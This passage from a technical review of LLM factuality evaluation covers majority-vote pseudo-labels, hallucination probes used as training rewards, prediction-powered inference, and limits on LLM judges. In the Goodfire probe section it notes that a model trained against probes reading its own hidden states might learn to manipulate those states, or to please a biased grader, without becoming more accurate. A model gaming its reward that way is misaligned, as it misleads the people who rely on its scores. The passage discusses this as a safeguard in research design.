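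Taking more samples doesn't always correct a wrong majority vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of a wrong vote. A small sample can produce one by chance, which happens less often with more samples. But if the model's most probable answer is wrong, more samples make a wrong vote more likely. For example, if a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, a vote of 15 samples is wrong 79% of the time and a vote of 101 samples is wrong 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues warn that without outside supervision such a majority "may still appear highly reliable".

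*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives no positive reward unless one answer is clearly ahead. This keeps a scattered vote from rewarding a random error, but a misconception that wins by a clear margin is still rewarded. Shafayat and colleagues delayed the collapse by training only on the easiest third of the problems. They could also stop training near peak accuracy by testing the model on labelled problems, and 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough.

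### Why training on wrong votes can still raise accuracy

If training only strengthened existing answers, the rise in accuracy on new problems is hard to explain. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that errors in the votes can cancel. Each training step combines adjustments from a few hundred problems and applies the total to the whole model. On the models they measured, a problem's own adjustment caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong votes largely cancel if each pushes the model in a different direction, while correct votes push in a shared direction and add up.

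They tested this by changing correct rewards into wrong ones and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the original. A cosine of 1 means the updates point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means they point in opposing directions. When 20% of the rewards were flipped at random, the cosine stayed at about 1. When they flipped the same share by a rule that targeted long correct answers and short wrong ones, it fell to 0.29, and with 31% flipped by that rule, it was −0.13. The pattern of errors therefore mattered far more than their number, much as it did when errors in answer keys changed a detector's AUROC.

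A model trained on majority votes also corrected some of its own wrong majority answers. Among 134 hard maths problems that it had not trained on, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start. After 20 training steps, 13 of those had a right one, about three times the number expected from resampling. On a set of 500 problems, training with votes raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with the answer key raised it to 84.5%.

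These experiments used maths, where a model's mistakes often differ from one problem to the next. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail where errors are shared across many problems, such as widely held misconceptions, but they didn't test this. The prediction is reasonable for factual questions, because a model that has learned a popular myth may get every question about it wrong in the same way.

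### Hallucination probes as training rewards

A probe trained on truth labels should be a better reward than agreement, since it contains some information from outside the model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried this in *Features as Rewards* (2026). They used Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. They had Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web and label the claims in Gemma's answers, then trained probes on those labels.

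The method works as follows:

1. One probe finds the names, dates and other checkable items in an answer, and a second estimates whether each is a hallucination.
2. When the second probe flags an item, Gemma chooses whether to keep it, retract it or correct it, and writes the change.
3. Further probes score retractions and corrections, and training rewards Gemma for high scores.

The reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma. If they had read those of the model being trained, that model might have learned to change its hidden states without making its answers more accurate.

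Hallucinations fell by 58% with the whole system running and the probes choosing the best of 32 attempted changes. Inserting the changes into the answer as Gemma wrote it accounted for 35 of the 58 points, apparently because Gemma hallucinated less once its answer contained corrections. The changes themselves accounted for another 13. The trained model on its own, with no probes running, hallucinated 10% less than the original. It made almost as many claims per answer (63.4 compared with 63.6), so the reduction didn't come from saying less.

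Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything. The saving depends on labels that Gemini had already produced.

Prasad and colleagues measured the result by having Gemini check the final answers with web search, which is a much better test than whether the probes' scores had improved. However, Gemini used the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels. If Gemini tends to reject obscure but true claims, the training could have taught Gemma to avoid them, which would raise its grade without making its answers more accurate. The researchers report that they audited the labels extensively by hand, which makes a gross error less likely. A stronger test would have people, or a grader built on different sources, compare answers from the original and trained models without knowing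 which was which.

The probes' figures also show why their flagged rate couldn't replace that check. When the system inserted changes into answers, the hallucination probe had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56 on the trained model, so it flagged only about two-thirds as many items as Gemini judged false.

Other researchers combine a detector with a separate source of truth during training. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) rewards overlap with a reference answer and subtracts a penalty when a frozen detector based on the model's attention rates the answer as risky. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards long answers for matching facts that the base model had already expressed and the researchers' procedure had verified, which avoids web searches during training. In the first method, a model that repeats a falsehood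 loses the reward for matching the reference, even if the detector misses the falsehood. The second method can lower the reward only if the verification caught the falsehood or the reward model detects it.

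## How many human labels can a detector save?

To estimate a model's error rate, people only have to label a random sample of its answers. If e is the error rate and m the margin of error at 95% confidence, the sample size is about

n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) / m²

Estimating an error rate near 20% to within 3 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0009, or about 683, labelled answers. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, labelling 683 claims would cost about $5,100. A detector can reduce the number of human labels needed even if it isn't accurate enough to replace them.

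### Correcting a detector's average with a random sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a few trusted labels with many cheap predictions. They tested the method on data from fields such as astronomy and ecology, but it works the same way for a model's answers:

1. The detector scores every answer.
2. People label a random sample of the answers.
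3. The researcher calculates how far the detector's average score in that sample is from the error rate that people found.
4. The researcher adds this difference to the detector's average over all the other answers.

Let d be the detector's score for an answer, and let y be 1 if a person judges the answer wrong and 0 if not. With n labelled and N unlabelled answers, the estimated error rate is

ê = (1/N) Σⱼ dⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − dᵢ)

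where the first sum covers the unlabelled answers and the second the labelled ones. Suppose a detector flags 17% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. In a labelled sample of 500, it flags 16%, while people find that 20% are wrong. The estimate is 17% + (20% − 16%) = 21%.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over all the samples people might have drawn. Because the sample is random, the detector's average score is expected to be the same in the sample as in the rest, so the two averages cancel and leave the true error rate. This holds even for a detector that flags nothing: both averages are zero, and the estimate is the error rate that people found. The flagged-rate correction, by contrast, fails when a detector's recall is close to its false-alarm rate.

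Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator". The labelled and unlabelled answers must come from the same source, so labels for last year's model can't correct a detector's scores for this year's. The detector also can't have been trained on the labels used for the correction, because a probe usually does better on its training answers than on new ones, which would make the correction too small. The method doesn't correct mistakes in the labels, so if people miss a quarter of the errors, the estimated error rate leaves them out.

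### Why the saving is the squared correlation

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one sample. A poor detector adds noise, and Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, point out that the original method can then be less precise than the human labels alone. They solve this by giving the detector a weight λ:

ê = ȳ + λ(d̄ᵤ − d̄ₗ)

Here ȳ is the error rate that people found, and d̄ᵤ and d̄ₗ are the detector's average scores on the unlabelled and labelled answers. In the example above, the detector flagged 16% of the labelled answers and 17% of the rest, so the labelled sample probably had a slightly lower error rate too. With λ = 1 the estimate is 21% as before, with λ = 0.4 it is 20.4%, and with λ = 0 it ignores the detector.

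The best weight follows from the variance, which measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to another. When there are many more unlabelled answers than labelled ones, the variance is

Var(ê) ≈ [Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, d) + λ² Var(d)] / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(y, d)/Var(d). If ρ is the correlation between the detector's scores and the human labels, the variance is then

Var(ê) ≈ Var(y)(1 − ρ²) / n

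With human labels alone, the variance would be Var(y)/n. The detector therefore reduces the number of labels needed for the same precision by a fraction ρ². *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) recommends this rule for planning studies. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the labels, cutting the 683 to about 512, and a correlation of 0.9 would save 81%.

A detector saves fewer labels when unlabelled answers are scarce, because ρ² is multiplied by N/(n + N), where n is the number of labelled answers and N is the number of unlabelled ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a researcher would need about 521 labels with 10,000 unlabelled answers and about 575 with only 1,000.

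The method doesn't need a threshold or a calibrated detector, since λ adjusts for the scale of the scores. The scores could be semantic entropy in nats, for example. Even a detector that tends to score right answers as more suspect than wrong ones can help, because λ can be negative.

### Fewer labels saved on better models

The detector saves far fewer labels on the stronger model than on the weaker one in the earlier example, where both make the same number of consistent errors. The last two rows of the table give the number of labels needed for a margin of a tenth of each model's error rate, which is 3 points for the weaker model and 1 point for the stronger one.

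| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30% | 10% |
| Correlation between flags and errors | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Best weight λ | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Labels saved with the best weight | 48% | 14% |
| Labels saved with λ = 1 | 38% | −16% |
| Labels needed without the detector | 896 | 3,457 |
| Labels needed with the detector | 465 | 2,967 |

For the stronger model, the original method with λ = 1 would need 16% more labels than not using the detector at all.

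Part of the drop comes from the model's error rate rather than the detector. Chen, Guo and Li show how to calculate the correlation from a classifier's recall, its false-alarm rate and the share of positive cases. For the weaker model, the detector has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If both stayed the same while the model's error rate fell from 30% to 5%, the AUROC would still be 0.85, but the saving would drop from 48% to 20%. A published AUROC alone is therefore not enough to calculate how many labels a detector can save on a benchmark.

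### The limit for judges no better than the model

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied LLM judges that grade models at least as capable as themselves. They proved that if a judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels is at most 0.5. Such a judge can save at most half of the human labels, however many unlabelled answers there are.

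This limit applies to any detector that is no more accurate than the model it grades, since accepting every answer would be right just as often as the model is. The stronger model in the table answers 90% of questions correctly, and the detector's verdicts on it are right 89.5% of the time, so the limit applies. The actual saving of 14% is far below it. On a model that is 95% accurate, a detector could save more than half of the labels only if it agreed with people on more than 95% of answers.

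High agreement with the correct labels doesn't guarantee that a detector will save any human labels. If a model gets 5% of answers wrong and a detector flags 5% at random, the detector classifies 90.5% of answers correctly, and the share it flags matches the true error rate on average. But its flags have zero correlation with the actual errors, so using them doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

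The proof assumes that the estimate is unbiased, that people label a uniformly random sample, and that the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and is right at least half the time. For prediction-powered inference, Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities. The limit loosens as the judge improves. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three quarters of the labels. A judge is most likely to be that accurate where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. This may be true for a grader that can look up the facts, but it is less likely for a reference-free detector.

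Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by grading models against another model's answers. The judge could save fewer than half of the human labels, except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts always increased the possible saving, but Llama 3.1 405B still couldn't save half of the labels on the stronger Claude 3.5. The limit depends only on how the judge compares with the model it grades, so it applies to newer models too.

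They also show why a benchmark shouldn't skip the correction. Suppose a judge grades several models that each answer correctly every question the judge does, plus some it gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so on true-or-false questions the best model gets the lowest score. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of MMLU questions correctly, but using its answers as the key put the ten leading models badly out of order.

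### Savings in practice

According to Dorner and colleagues, earlier work on evaluating models this way rarely gained more than the equivalent of 50% extra labels, or a saving of one third of the human labels. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) studied machine translation, using six datasets in which people had scored the output of 11 to 17 systems. When they compared systems using only an LLM-based metric, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Adding 20 to 200 human-scored examples brought this close to 95%, with narrower intervals than the human scores alone gave.

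To compare two systems, Gao and colleagues subtract one system's score from the other's on each input, once for the human scores and once for the metric. The saving is then the squared correlation between these two sets of differences. In a factuality benchmark, the detector would have to recognise the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Many probes partly detect how hard a question is, which affects both models' scores in the same direction. Such a probe could save labels when estimating each model's error rate but very few when comparing the two.

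Gao and colleagues also found that a comparison should use the same inputs for both systems, because using different ones increased the variance by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. With few labels, the standard significance test too often showed a difference where none existed, partly because the researchers had to estimate λ from the same small sample. A permutation test, which compares the result with those from random swaps between the two systems, was more reliable.

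*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the closest application to factuality. The researchers estimated how often Gemini 2.5 Pro's biographies of 524 computer scientists were consistent with known facts about each person. For the predictions, they had up to three copies of a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, debate each case. With 250 labels, their method gave narrower intervals and smaller errors than the labels alone at every budget they tried.

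But those labels were majority votes of five judgments by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers cite earlier work in which such votes matched human judgments more than 95% of the time. If the two Gemini models make some of the same mistakes, the smaller one will predict the larger one's votes better than it would predict human labels, and the saving in human labels will be smaller than the one measured. The graders were also given the known facts, so the result is weak evidence about reference-free detectors.

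We can use earlier tests with human labels to estimate roughly how many labels a detector would save. SelfCheckGPT's correlation of 0.783 with human scores for whole GPT-3 articles implies that it would save 61% of labels. That is probably too optimistic for a current model, given how many errors GPT-3 made. On the HalluEntity biographies, where 15% of entities were false, the precision and recall of Focus imply a correlation of 0.38 and a saving of about 15%.

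### Choosing which answers people check

A reviewer with little time can sensibly start with the answers that the detector flags, but checking only those will underestimate the error rate. In 1,000 answers from the stronger model in the table, the detector flags 85, of which 40 are wrong. A reviewer who checked only those 85 would estimate an error rate of 4%, when the true rate is 10%. The detector misses the other 60 errors because they are self-consistent.

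Answers that a detector doesn't flag can still contain many errors. *HalluScan* (2026) sorted 600 answers into eight equal groups by how consistent they were with other samples. The hallucination rate was 73% in the least consistent group but still 36% in the most consistent one. The rate varied much more by subject. It was 2.5% for common-sense questions and 93% for scientific ones. Sampling each subject separately would probably save more labels on a benchmark like this than relying on the detector.

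*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a common strategy in which people label only the items that a language model was least confident about. No formula can correct the resulting estimate without further assumptions, because the confident answers had no chance of selection. If every answer has some known chance π of selection, there is a simple correction called inverse-probability weighting:

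ê = (1/M) Σᵢ [dᵢ + (sᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − dᵢ)]

where M is the total number of answers and s is 1 for those that people label and 0 for the rest. An answer with a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times, to stand for the four like it that nobody checked.

For the stronger model, people could check all 85 flagged answers and a random fifth of the 915 unflagged ones. They would find 40 errors in the first group and, on average, 12 in the second. Counting each of those 12 five times gives 60, for a total of 100 errors in 1,000 answers, which matches the true rate of 10%.

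That plan takes 268 labels and has a margin of error of about 2.9 points, hardly better than the 3.1 points from 268 answers chosen completely at random. It checks too few of the unflagged answers, which account for most of the uncertainty. The most efficient plan samples each group at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of its labels, which is 0.50 for flagged answers and 0.25 for unflagged ones, so people would check flagged answers only about twice as often. With a large pool of answers, this would save 20% of the labels, compared with 14% for a uniformly random sample corrected by the detector.

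Newer methods set a separate probability of human labeling for each answer. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, request human labels in proportion to the uncertainty that remains after one or more automated predictions. These methods work best if the uncertainty score is high where the detector is likely to be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) cautions that the relationship between a model's confidence and its correctness varies between models and tasks. A low uncertainty score on a self-consistent error, one the model repeats across samples, would give that answer a small chance of selection and, if selected, a very large weight. Setting a minimum probability for every answer keeps a few such cases from dominating the estimate.

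Some auditors may also want to use the first labels to decide what to check next. According to *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), the labels are then no longer independent, so the usual theory doesn't directly apply. The paper develops a method for this case.

### The alternative annotator test

Prediction-powered inference keeps people involved for every new model. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for deciding whether an automated grader can take over the labelling instead. It needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 randomly chosen examples, and works as follows:

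1. Leave out one annotator. For each example, calculate how often the automated grader agrees with the remaining annotators, and how often the excluded annotator does.
2. Calculate the share of examples on which the grader does at least as well as the excluded annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the grader's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance ε, which reflects the lower cost of automated grading.
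4. Repeat this for each annotator and correct for having run several tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 claims the excluded annotator agrees better with the other annotators on 12, the grader does on 8, and they tie on 80. The annotator then does at least as well as the grader on 92% of claims, and the grader does at least as well as the annotator on 88%. With ε = 0.10, the grader doesn't win (p = 0.09). With ε = 0.15, it wins (p = 0.008) even though it did slightly worse than the annotator.

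Calderon and colleagues tried six language models with four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine datasets, at least one of the 24 combinations passed. This result is encouraging but somewhat generous, because when 24 combinations are tried on the same examples, one may pass by luck. Retesting the combinations that passed on new examples would guard against that.

The test assumes that the other annotators' labels are a good substitute for the truth. If the annotators and the grader all share a misconception, the grader still gets full credit. Agreement with the specialists who missed at least a quarter of the errors planted in research reports would have been weak evidence that a grader was accurate.

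Rare errors cause another problem, because a detector that never flags anything can pass the test. If three annotators agree on all 100 claims and mark five as false, this detector ties with each annotator on 95 claims and loses on five. With ε = 0.10, it beats all three annotators (p = 0.012 each, still significant after the correction). Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels, which a factuality benchmark for accurate models would need.

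The original test was designed for cases where the same people label all the examples. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement by repeatedly drawing human labels for each item and replacing one with the automated grader's. The grader passes if the mixed panels agree about as well as the all-human ones. About 100 items were often enough, and language models passed in about half of the real-world setups, depending mainly on the task. A reference-free detector could take either test once someone had chosen a threshold on separate answers. It would need retesting for each new model it examines, because its mistakes depend on that model.
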